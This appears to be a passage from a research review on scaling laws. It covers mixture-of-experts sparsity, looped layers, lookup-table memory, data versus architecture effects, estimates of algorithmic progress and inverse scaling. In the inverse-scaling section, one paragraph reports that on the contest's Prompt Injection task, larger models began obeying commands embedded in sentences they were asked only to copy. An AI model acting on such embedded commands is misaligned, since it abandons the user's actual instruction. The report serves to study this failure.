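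Later studies let the number of tokens vary. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, defined sparsity, S, as the share of experts that a token skips, and added it to the 2022 loss formula:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1−S)^λ + d/((1−S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total parameter count. The fitted values of δ and γ both round to 0.160, so the fourth term depends almost entirely on (1−S) × N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. That term is a penalty for having too few of them. The third term falls as sparsity rises, because the fitted value of λ is −0.167. The formula therefore requires both the total and the active parameter count.

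The experiments covered sparsities from 0 to 98 percent and budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations. If we take (1−S) × N as the active parameter count, the published coefficients imply the following best designs at the largest budget.

| Sparsity | Best total N | Active parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (dense) | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.27 |
| 75% | 8 billion | 2 billion | 2.16 |
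| 95% | 35 billion | 1.7 billion | 2.06 |

As sparsity rises, the best model has more total parameters but fewer active ones, so it can train on more tokens with the same compute. Abnar and colleagues give no single figure for the reduction in compute, but their formula implies that a model with 95 percent sparsity needs about 1.4 × 10^20 operations to match the best dense model at 10^21. This sevenfold reduction is probably slightly too high, because attention weights always run, which puts the true active share above 5 percent. The formula also fits less well at high sparsity. It explained 99 percent of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68 percent among held-out models with 98 percent sparsity, about the sparsity of V4.1-Flash.

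A sparser design is not always better. When memory limits the total parameter count, a sparser model has fewer active parameters, and at some point this loss outweighs the benefit of training on more tokens. Abnar and colleagues found that a dense design was best under most budgets for models below about 500 million parameters.

The Ling team at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, measured the saving directly. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and fitted

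leverage = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761 log C − 0.117 log G + 0.0167 (log G)²)

Â is approximately A + 0.016, where A is the share of experts that a token uses. G measures how finely the designers divided the experts, and is twice the model's width divided by the expert's inner width. The best value of G is about 11. The formula reproduces the published prediction when the logarithms are base 10 for C and base 2 for G. With those bases, a model with A = 3.1 percent and G = 12 has a leverage of 7.2 at 10^22 operations, but only about 4.6 at 10^20. Because of the added 0.016, further sparsity can't raise the leverage above about 14 at 10^22 operations when G = 12.

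The main experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 operations, so the team tested the prediction on a larger pair of models. They compared Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, with a dense model of 6.1 billion. After a trillion tokens each, the losses differed by about 0.01, which at this size is equivalent to about 14 percent of a dense model's parameters. The MoE model averaged 45.5 on benchmarks and the dense one 44.0. A six- or sevenfold saving looks sound at this scale, though one pair of models can't confirm the whole formula.

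These three studies disagree about how the saving changes with scale. It shrinks with model size in Clark and colleagues' law and grows with compute in Tian and colleagues' law, while Abnar and colleagues saw no clear change across their budgets. Tian and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Clark's team to that team's use of a fixed 130 billion training tokens, since an MoE model needs more training data than a dense model with the same budget. Tian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size to each budget, so their result deserves more weight. But V4.1-Flash used over 10,000 times the compute of the largest runs behind their formula, so the formula can't reliably estimate its dense equivalent.

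*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refits Abnar and colleagues' formula to new runs and finds an effect in the same direction: as sparsity rises, total parameters increase, active parameters decrease and loss falls, at all five budgets tested. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best division of compute between experts and attention shifts as training compute grows, and shifts faster in less sparse models. This may matter little in practice, since Tian and colleagues could vary attention's share of compute from 20 to 50 percent with minimal effect on loss. All these savings are in arithmetic operations. They leave out the memory needed to store idle experts and the time needed to move data between chips, which can make a very sparse model slower or more expensive than its operation count suggests.

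### Whether facts and reasoning follow the same count

An idle expert can still store information, so factual recall may depend on total parameters. Reasoning may depend more on how much computation each token receives. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total number of parameters.

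Abnar and colleagues applied a stricter test by comparing models at equal loss. Sparsity made little difference on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but denser models did better on reading comprehension. They suspected that the sparse models spent too little compute per token, and tried to supply more by having existing models answer school mathematics problems with worked solutions of different lengths. The one MoE model in the comparison gained more accuracy per extra word than dense models with similar active parameter counts. This fits their explanation, but a single MoE model is weak evidence.

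Results for the Ling pair varied by task. The MoE model scored lower than the dense model on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0), but higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (29.8 against 23.7), and on a logic test (61.3 against 55.6). A general weakness in reasoning would not produce that pattern. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) also describes the benefits of MoE as varying widely between tasks.

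DeepSeek's own comparison of its base models, before any fine-tuning, points the same way on facts.

| | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total backbone parameters | 284 billion | 552 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 49 billion |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 42.3 | 55.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 68.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
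| HumanEval (short programs) | 69.5 | 79.4 | 76.8 |
| MATH | 57.4 | 61.1 | 64.5 |

Between the two Flash models, the total parameter count nearly doubles while the active count rises by at most a quarter, and the factual score rises by 12 points. Programming scores don't follow either count. DeepSeek also improved its training data and added lookup tables between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of total parameters.

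### Running the same layers again

A looped model does the reverse of an MoE model. It sends each token through a block of layers, feeds the output back into the same block, and repeats this several times before making a prediction. Each repeat adds computation but no weights. Abnar and colleagues described this weight sharing as negative sparsity and left it for future work.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained models with one, two, four and eight passes, over a roughly fiftyfold range of compute. They fitted

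L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

where N_rec is the number of parameters inside the loop, N_once is the number outside it, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through one block would be worth as much as four separate blocks. If φ were 0, the extra passes would achieve nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four passes make a looped parameter worth about 1.9 ordinary ones, and eight passes make it worth 2.6.

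In their example, a model with 410 million parameters and four passes performs like an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. These figures fit a model with about 190 million parameters inside the loop and 220 million outside. Looping therefore saves memory but wastes training compute, at least when the aim is low loss. *Parcae* (2026) also reports predictable scaling laws for looping, but only in small models, and cautions that models trained with more passes need more passes at inference to reach the same quality.

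Since φ is estimated from loss, it doesn't show which abilities improve with extra passes through the same weights. If Abnar and colleagues are right that reading comprehension depends on compute per token, extra passes should help with it. They should help much less with factual recall, because reusing weights adds no capacity to store facts.

### Parameters that work as a lookup table

The remaining 196 billion parameters of V4.1-Flash belong to Engram, a memory that DeepSeek introduced in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). At two of the model's layers, Engram converts the last two, last three and last four tokens of the text into row numbers in large tables, then retrieves those rows and joins them into one list of numbers. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that a gate then compares this list with the model's current representation of the text. The gate lets the retrieved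 information through if the two fit and suppresses most of it if they don't. It tends to open for names and fixed phrases.

Each token reads only 12,288 of the 196 billion numbers, about one in 16 million. A table row only supplies stored numbers, whereas an expert performs a calculation when the router selects it. Even so, when DeepSeek's researchers enlarged the tables from about 258,000 slots to 10 million, adding up to 13 billion parameters, the loss fell along a power law with no extra computation. The tables in V4.1-Flash are about 15 times larger, so the experiment doesn't show how much they contribute to that model.

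### What each choice of N does to a forecast

These results refute the assumption that one parameter count is enough for every architecture, but they don't refute scaling laws. Loss still changes smoothly and predictably within each type of model, and the looped formula reduces to the ordinary one when r is 1. A law for current models needs at least one more variable, such as sparsity or the number of passes. Its coefficients also depend on details like the routing method; changing that method moved Clark and colleagues' cutoff by a factor of eleven.

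Ling-mini-beta shows the effect of leaving that variable out of a forecast. The table below applies the 2022 law, with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients, to a trillion training tokens.

| Value used for N | Predicted loss | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Active, 0.85 billion | 2.28 | 2.8 doublings too small |
| Dense model with nearly equal loss, 6.1 billion | 2.09 | none |
| Total, 17.5 billion | 2.03 | 1.5 doublings too large |

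At one doubling a year, a forecast based on the active count would be almost three years too late, and one based on the total count would be a year and a half too early. For the looped model with 410 million parameters, the stored count is half a doubling too small, while counting every pass as new parameters gives a figure about 0.8 of a doubling too large.

Forecasting from compute instead of parameter count solves only part of the problem. Ling-mini-beta was trained with about 5 × 10^21 operations, but it matched a dense model trained with seven times as much compute. A scaling law fitted to dense models would therefore underestimate its performance. A forecaster can correct for this with a measured value of that compute ratio, called leverage, if the measurement comes from a similar design at a similar scale.

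The choice of N can also change which of two models counts as larger. V4.1-Flash is about eight times the size of a dense 70-billion-parameter model by its backbone total, but less than a quarter of the size by its active count. If it scored lower than the dense model on some test, a chart would show a larger model doing worse only if it used the total. The total is probably the better guide to factual recall, but neither count is adequate for predicting loss without a fitted correction.

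## How much do data and training methods explain that size and architecture do not?

Two dense models with the same architecture, parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) can still score very differently. Their developers may have chosen different text, filtered it differently, or used another optimizer or learning rate. In a standard scaling law, D counts every token equally, whether it comes from spam or a textbook.

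### Predicting scores from more than size

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much details of a model's design and training data improve predictions of its performance. They collected 92 open dense transformers without fine-tuning, nearly all from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters including embeddings. For each model they recorded design features, such as depth, width and type of normalization, and data features, such as the shares of web pages, code and books. Few developers publish their training text, so the team also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. The share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the documented share of web data.

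The team then used XGBoost to fit a regression for each benchmark. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team began with N and D alone and repeatedly added whichever feature most reduced the error on held-out models, until no addition reduced it further. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | N and D | With added features | Relative gain |
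|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

Across the benchmarks, adding the other features reduced the error left after accounting for N and D by 3 to 28 percent. On MMLU, N and D remove about two thirds of the original error, and the other features remove less than a twentieth. The true gains are probably a little smaller, because the team chose the features using the same 92 models on which it measured the gains. The regression's MMLU predictions are still off by 3.5 points on average. Differences in text quality could explain some of that error, since a category like "web pages" includes both good and bad text.

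The share of code in the training data was among the most informative features. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 percent code did better on HumanEval and worse on language tasks, and 15 to 25 percent seemed the best compromise between the two. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Design features unrelated to size mattered less. Liu and colleagues associated three popular components with gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points, after adjusting for size, tokens and a bias towards reporting large effects.

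The largest of those three gains shows why a regression over released models can't establish causes. That gain, 3.4 points of accuracy, is for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share stored values. Developers adopted it to save memory when a model generates text, and there is little reason for it to raise accuracy that much. The gain more likely appears because grouped-query attention became common in newer models, which also had better data. The same problem affects the estimates for N and D. Newer models tend to have both more tokens and better filtering, so the estimated effect of the number of tokens may include gains that came from the filtering.

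To test causes directly, the team trained 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, varying the shares of code and web text. The code results held up, and about 8 percent code was best for language tasks alone. The web result held for accuracy on TruthfulQA, but a more sensitive measure based on loss did not fully follow the expected order. These experiments provide causal evidence, but only at one small model size and early in training.

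### Same data, same loss, similar results

A stronger design changes one thing at a time and retrains. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this for data, architecture, tokenizer, size, context length and optimizer settings, using more than 6,000 saved models. They fitted

L_task = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

L_text is the loss on ordinary text, and L_task is the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two E terms are lower limits on these losses, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. A model moves along this curve as it trains. Changing only how fast a model learns does not shift the curve, but a change that alters what the model can do at a given loss produces a new one.

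Changing the training data shifted the curve a lot. Changing the architecture or tokenizer shifted it slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings hardly shifted it at all. The example below compares a Llama transformer with Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. Each model has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens.

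| Training data | Text loss, Mamba / Llama | Task loss, Mamba / Llama | MMLU loss, Mamba / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 / 3.58 | 3.88 / 4.04 | 2.14 / 2.24 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 3.41 / 3.41 | 4.70 / 4.68 | 4.51 / 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 / 3.58 | 4.75 / 4.78 | 5.04 / 5.33 |

Two Llama models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4, have the same text loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Swapping the architecture changes the task loss by at most 0.16. The architectures don't match exactly, since on FineWeb-Edu the transformer has the lower text loss but the higher task loss.

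The result suggests that architecture affects a model's abilities mainly through the loss it reaches. A better design reaches a given loss with less compute, and that loss and the data then determine the benchmark results. A forecaster can therefore reuse a curve that predicts task results from loss when the architecture changes, but not when the data changes. However, the evidence is about task loss, which changes more smoothly than accuracy. On the harder ARC science questions, the curve fitted Mamba's loss as well as it did on other tasks, even though Mamba never beat random guessing.

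Work from 2026 mostly supports this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and others on paraphrases. On each benchmark, performance followed a single curve as a function of loss across all the runs. Repeating or rewording text thus seems to affect the relation between loss and performance less than choosing different text does.

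*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested whether an architecture's advantage depends on the data by comparing a standard transformer with a modified one, Untied-Grow, on FineWeb and its educational subset. Untied-Grow raised the loss exponent from 0.1113 to 0.1168 on FineWeb and from 0.1095 to 0.1146 on the educational subset. Both differences imply that its compute advantage grows by 11 or 12 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching GPT-3's scores on a set of downstream tasks took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute with FineWeb as with the educational subset. Architecture and data therefore had largely separate effects in this experiment.

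The rule has exceptions. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that in models trained on chemical data, loss fell steadily with size and data but failed to predict results on some tasks. This evidence comes from a different domain and from models of at most 204 million parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse language models did worse than dense ones on reading comprehension at equal loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues themselves cite a 2024 result in which growing a model's depth during training changed how loss translated into accuracy. They also suspect that sharing weights between the embedding and the output layer may shift the curve. The rule is therefore a good default for standard models, but a forecaster should check it for unusual designs.

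### Capability per parameter over time

If data and training methods keep improving, models should need fewer parameters each year to reach the same capability. The "densing law" (Xiao et al., 2025) gives a rate for this improvement. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarises it as a doubling of capability per parameter about every 3.5 months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023.

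That example doesn't fit the rate. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.5 months each. Even two years at that rate would shrink 70 billion parameters to about 600 million. The example is much weaker evidence of progress than the headline rate, though it may not involve the best small model available.

Capability per parameter also rises when developers train small models for longer. By the corrected 2022 scaling law, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 16 trillion tokens to match a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. The smaller model has nearly twice the capability per parameter, but training it takes over four times as much compute, and neither the data nor the method has improved. Anyone applying the densing law to a forecast of training compute would count this as progress, even though it uses compute less efficiently.

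Benchmark-targeted training also inflates scores. If developers add practice questions that resemble a test, the score rises and the model looks equivalent to a larger one, even if its other abilities haven't changed. Even small increases matter, because scores rise slowly with size. Li's figures for one factual test imply that doubling N adds about 4.5 percentage points. On a test with that slope, gaining 4.5 points from practice questions would look like a doubling in size. This especially affects a trend based on the best model at each date, because it uses the highest scores, including the most inflated ones.

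Li argues that the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning but not for facts, which a model has to store one by one. He built a test of 1,400 questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones, and ran it on open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Parameter count explained 91 percent of the variation in scores. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models of the same size gained 0.13 percentage points a month (95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the 1.29 points the densing law would have required.

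This is good evidence against a 3.5-month doubling for facts, but the upper end of the interval still allows a doubling about every 14 months. The link with size may also be weaker than it looks, because Li discarded any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removed some of the cases where size did not help. Still, a forecaster who expects small models to catch up should expect them to do so on reasoning tests well before they do on tests of obscure knowledge.

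### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer method needs to match an older one. In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of historical language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this figure could be about ten times too high, because newer methods and larger budgets tend to appear together.

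Other estimates cover a wide range, partly because they measure different quantities.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Quantity that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, against older networks | 2.1 times | Training compute for equal loss |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | Training compute for equal performance |
| *Price of Progress* | about 3 times | Cost of running a model, apart from cheaper hardware |
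| Densing law | about 11 times | Parameters for equal benchmark scores |
| MIRI | 16 times (median) | Training compute to match existing models |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating similar figures in such a list as agreement. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and others, gives nearly the same rate as Ho and colleagues, but it measures how fast the cost of using a model falls. Much of that saving may come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This makes an existing ability cheaper but doesn't necessarily help anyone build a more capable model.

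The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, since later developers can copy methods and distil from stronger models. Newer models may also have been trained more specifically for benchmarks. It forecasts a gain of about 20 times over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, which includes every estimate in the table.

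In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI says that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress.

### A few large changes or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contribution of each component. They removed newer components one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most removals less than doubled the compute, and changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold when the individual gains, including the switch from older networks, were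 multiplied together.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017, at several scales. The transformer's loss fell along a steeper power law, so its advantage grew with compute. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At 2023 compute levels, the extrapolated advantage is 352-fold.

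| Change | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Dividing compute between N and D by the 2022 law | 3.7 |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88 percent of the total gain when it is divided logarithmically, as is usual for a product. At small scales, the total gain stays below 100-fold, even with generous allowances for data and tokenizers. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger MoE models would appear to improve by 63 percent a year against LSTMs, but not at all against dense transformers.

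The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and at 20 tokens per parameter the largest would take about 10^17 operations to train. The 2023 level is 1.3 × 10^22, about five orders of magnitude higher. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25 percent either way, but that check doesn't cover every way the extrapolation could fail.

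This account seems to conflict with the view that data drives most progress, which *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also defends. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that improvements in data contributed more than improvements in model design. But they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

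Most of the conflict arises because the studies cover different periods. The switch from LSTMs to transformers began in 2017, before Patel and Han's comparison starts. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers with and without the components introduced since 2017 scale almost identically, which leaves data as a plausible main source of later gains. They ran no experiments on data and left it out of the 3,360 figure because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. The balance may also be shifting away from data, since *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* notes that by 2025 large developers had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes and new optimizers.

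Tuning has less effect as models grow. When Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings, only 7.9 percent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Poor tuning can therefore distort the results of the small models used to fit a scaling law more than those of the large model the law is meant to predict.

### Ranking the omitted factors

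The table ranks the omitted factors by how much extra training compute each is worth. It leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because that switch can't explain differences between two transformers.

| Omitted factor | Worth in training compute | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.5 to 10 times | Depends heavily on the test |
| Training for long reasoning | about 10 times | A single estimate; also makes the model costlier to use |
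| Sparse experts | 2 to 7 times | Studies disagree on whether the gain grows with scale |
| Optimizer and normalization | under 2 times each | The gains overlap |
| Depth and width | up to about 1.3 times | Larger for badly tuned deep models |

The top two places could easily be reversed. The figure for reasoning is Ho and Berg's 2025 estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite but do not test. For data, Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, while the developers of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. Data ranks first here because it also changes which tasks a model does well on at a given loss, an effect that controlled experiments support. The upper end of the range for sparse experts is better measured, because Tian and colleagues compared two trained models directly.

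These differences are large compared with the gap between neighbouring model sizes. Training a 13-billion-parameter model takes only 1.9 times as much compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. A threefold advantage in data could plausibly put the smaller model ahead, but a better ratio of depth to width would rarely be enough.

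## How often do larger models score worse than smaller ones, and why?

On some tests, larger models score worse than smaller ones even though their loss is lower. In inverse scaling, scores fall as models grow, across the whole range tested. In U-shaped scaling, scores fall and then rise. Scores can also vary irregularly, changing direction several times or dipping at a single size. A steady fall across many sizes suggests that training itself pushes models towards the wrong answer, whereas a dip at one size may only reflect how developers trained that model.

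### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants had to show the trend on GPT-3. The organisers then checked it on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win because of a quirk in one model family. They defined a larger model as one trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more data. They gave third prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions but no first or second prizes, in large part because the entries didn't convincingly demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

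They sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes.

| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, Redefine, Prompt Injection | Told to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", the model writes "fonder" |
| Imitation of human mistakes | Modus Tollens | Given that John would have a dog if he had any pet, and has no dog, the model rejects the conclusion that he has no pet |
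| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA, Sig Figs, Pattern Match Suppression, Into the Unknown | Asked what a beagle is not, the model picks "dog" |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | After ten examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, the model approves a bad bet that happened to win |

Human raters agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time, so badly written questions can't explain much of the decline. The causes are less certain. For instance, the correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", and most models scored close to either 100 or 0 percent, so a growing tendency to answer "No" to this kind of prompt would produce the same curve as a logical error.

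On the Prompt Injection task, unlike the others, results improved with model size and then got worse. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Small models couldn't copy the sentences. Models trained with about 10^21 operations could, but larger ones began to obey the commands. A forecaster who had seen only the smaller models' results would have predicted steady improvement.

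### What happened at larger scale

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest used about 4.5 times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

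A task can count as U-shaped even if the largest model scores below the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this happened with PaLM on Memo Trap, Resisting Correction, NeQA and Modus Tollens. Scores kept falling on four other tasks, so the largest PaLM, with 540 times as many parameters as the smallest, did worse on 8 of the 11 tasks. Performance recovered strongly only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. With just four model sizes, each upturn depends on one or two models.

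Changing the prompt also had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, three of the four falling curves became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. When the example also included its reasoning, PaLM scored close to 100 percent on Modus Tollens at every size. A falling curve therefore describes a set of models under one prompt, and the forecast for the same task under another prompt could be the opposite.

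The best-known reversal came with GPT-4. Accuracy on the Hindsight Neglect task had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 reversed the trend. McKenzie and colleagues put GPT-4's score at 100 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses this task to illustrate inverse scaling.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count, training data or training method, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to size. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors. On other tasks they tested, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

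### What the published rates measure

The 11 winners out of 99 entries don't measure how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants were looking for failures. Later studies have counted how often larger models score worse than smaller ones on ordinary tests.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them, or 39 percent, scores improved smoothly enough to fit a simple curve. The other 28 showed inverse, non-monotonic, noisy or trendless behaviour, or a sudden breakthrough. How a task was classified depended on the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was non-monotonic in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in a 2025 study that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, improved in Gadre and colleagues'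 data but showed no trend in the 2025 study, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss.

*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, from four families with between 1 billion and 241 billion total parameters. It compared every pair of model sizes within a family on each category with at least 20 questions. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The uncorrected p-value was below 0.05 in only 133 of those cases, or 1.3 percent of all comparisons, which is no more than sampling noise could produce.

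Some cases are too lopsided to be noise, however. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 45 jigsaw questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the reverse happened only 9 times. Thirteen categories produced such cases in at least three of the four families, which suggests that something about the tasks contributes. Bad answer keys explain a minority of the errors. Three of the researchers checked a sample of questions that only the smaller model had answered correctly, and judged that the larger model was really wrong on 84 percent of them.

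In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared small and large models on individual questions. On 115 of 1,485 questions (7.7 percent) from five common benchmarks, models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models with more than about 70 billion.

| Study | What it counts | Condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Tasks | No smooth, predictable improvement | 28 of 46 (61%) |
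| Saxena and colleagues | Pairs of models on one question category | Smaller model at least five questions ahead | 375 of 10,434 (3.6%) |
| Hakim | Single questions | Small models more accurate on average | 115 of 1,485 (7.7%) |

These percentages can't be compared or averaged. The 61 percent includes tasks on which larger models improve suddenly or with a lot of scatter. Lourie and colleagues also plotted scores against loss on a validation text rather than model size, so their figure is weak evidence of how often a larger model scores worse than a smaller one.

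The vision-language figure counts the same category many times, and its 375 cases come from only 115 categories. A family with eight sizes has 28 pairs, and one badly performing model can produce a case in up to seven of them. The five-question threshold is also uneven, since it equals 25 percentage points in a category of 20 questions but less than half a point in the largest category, which has 1,109. Hakim's figure depends on how many large models took part. Each model's result on a single question is either right or wrong, so with few large models, two or three unlucky answers can make a question count as inverse.

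### How lower loss can lead to worse answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have written, which is not always the answer a user wants. A larger model has learned common phrases more thoroughly, so it assigns a higher probability to the familiar ending of a quotation even when it is told to give a different one. In the Resisting Correction task, small models usually copied a sentence with its spelling mistake intact, while larger ones more often corrected it. Some models fine-tuned to follow instructions or satisfy human raters showed a stronger decline on this task, so such training doesn't reliably remove the problem.

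Errors in the training text have a similar effect. On TruthfulQA, larger models in the original experiments repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of Codex, a model fine-tuned on Python code. Larger versions wrote more correct programs overall, but the gap between their results on clean prompts and on prompts with subtle bugs grew with size, presumably because buggy code tends to precede more buggy code and the larger models were better at matching the quality of the code in the prompt.

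A distractor task can produce a complete U-shape. Suppose that a model answers two-choice questions by doing the real task with probability t, by doing an easier but wrong task with probability d, and by guessing the rest of the time. Its expected accuracy is then

accuracy = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

A small model has t and d near zero and scores about 50 percent. In NeQA, a medium-sized model knows that a beagle is a dog but misses the word "not", so d rises before t does and accuracy drops below chance. When an even larger model handles the negation, t rises, d falls and accuracy rises again. The score can therefore fall and then rise even while both skills develop smoothly.

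Scores below chance are informative here, because a model that had failed to learn would stay near 50 percent. But Wei and colleagues call the distractor explanation speculative, and they didn't measure the two skills separately. The explanation also doesn't predict when the upturn will come, because the falling part of the curve doesn't show when t will start to rise. An upturn is even less certain for memorised text and imitated errors, because further training on the same kind of text may strengthen the habit. GPT-4's poor result on Memo Trap fits that concern.

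### Long answers

A model may also be able to answer a question correctly but go wrong while writing a long response. To test this, Hakim ran seven models on the 115 questions where larger models had done worse. Three were small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, and four were large, with 32 to 405 billion. Each model answered under three conditions: with no length limit, with a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, and with only the final answer allowed.

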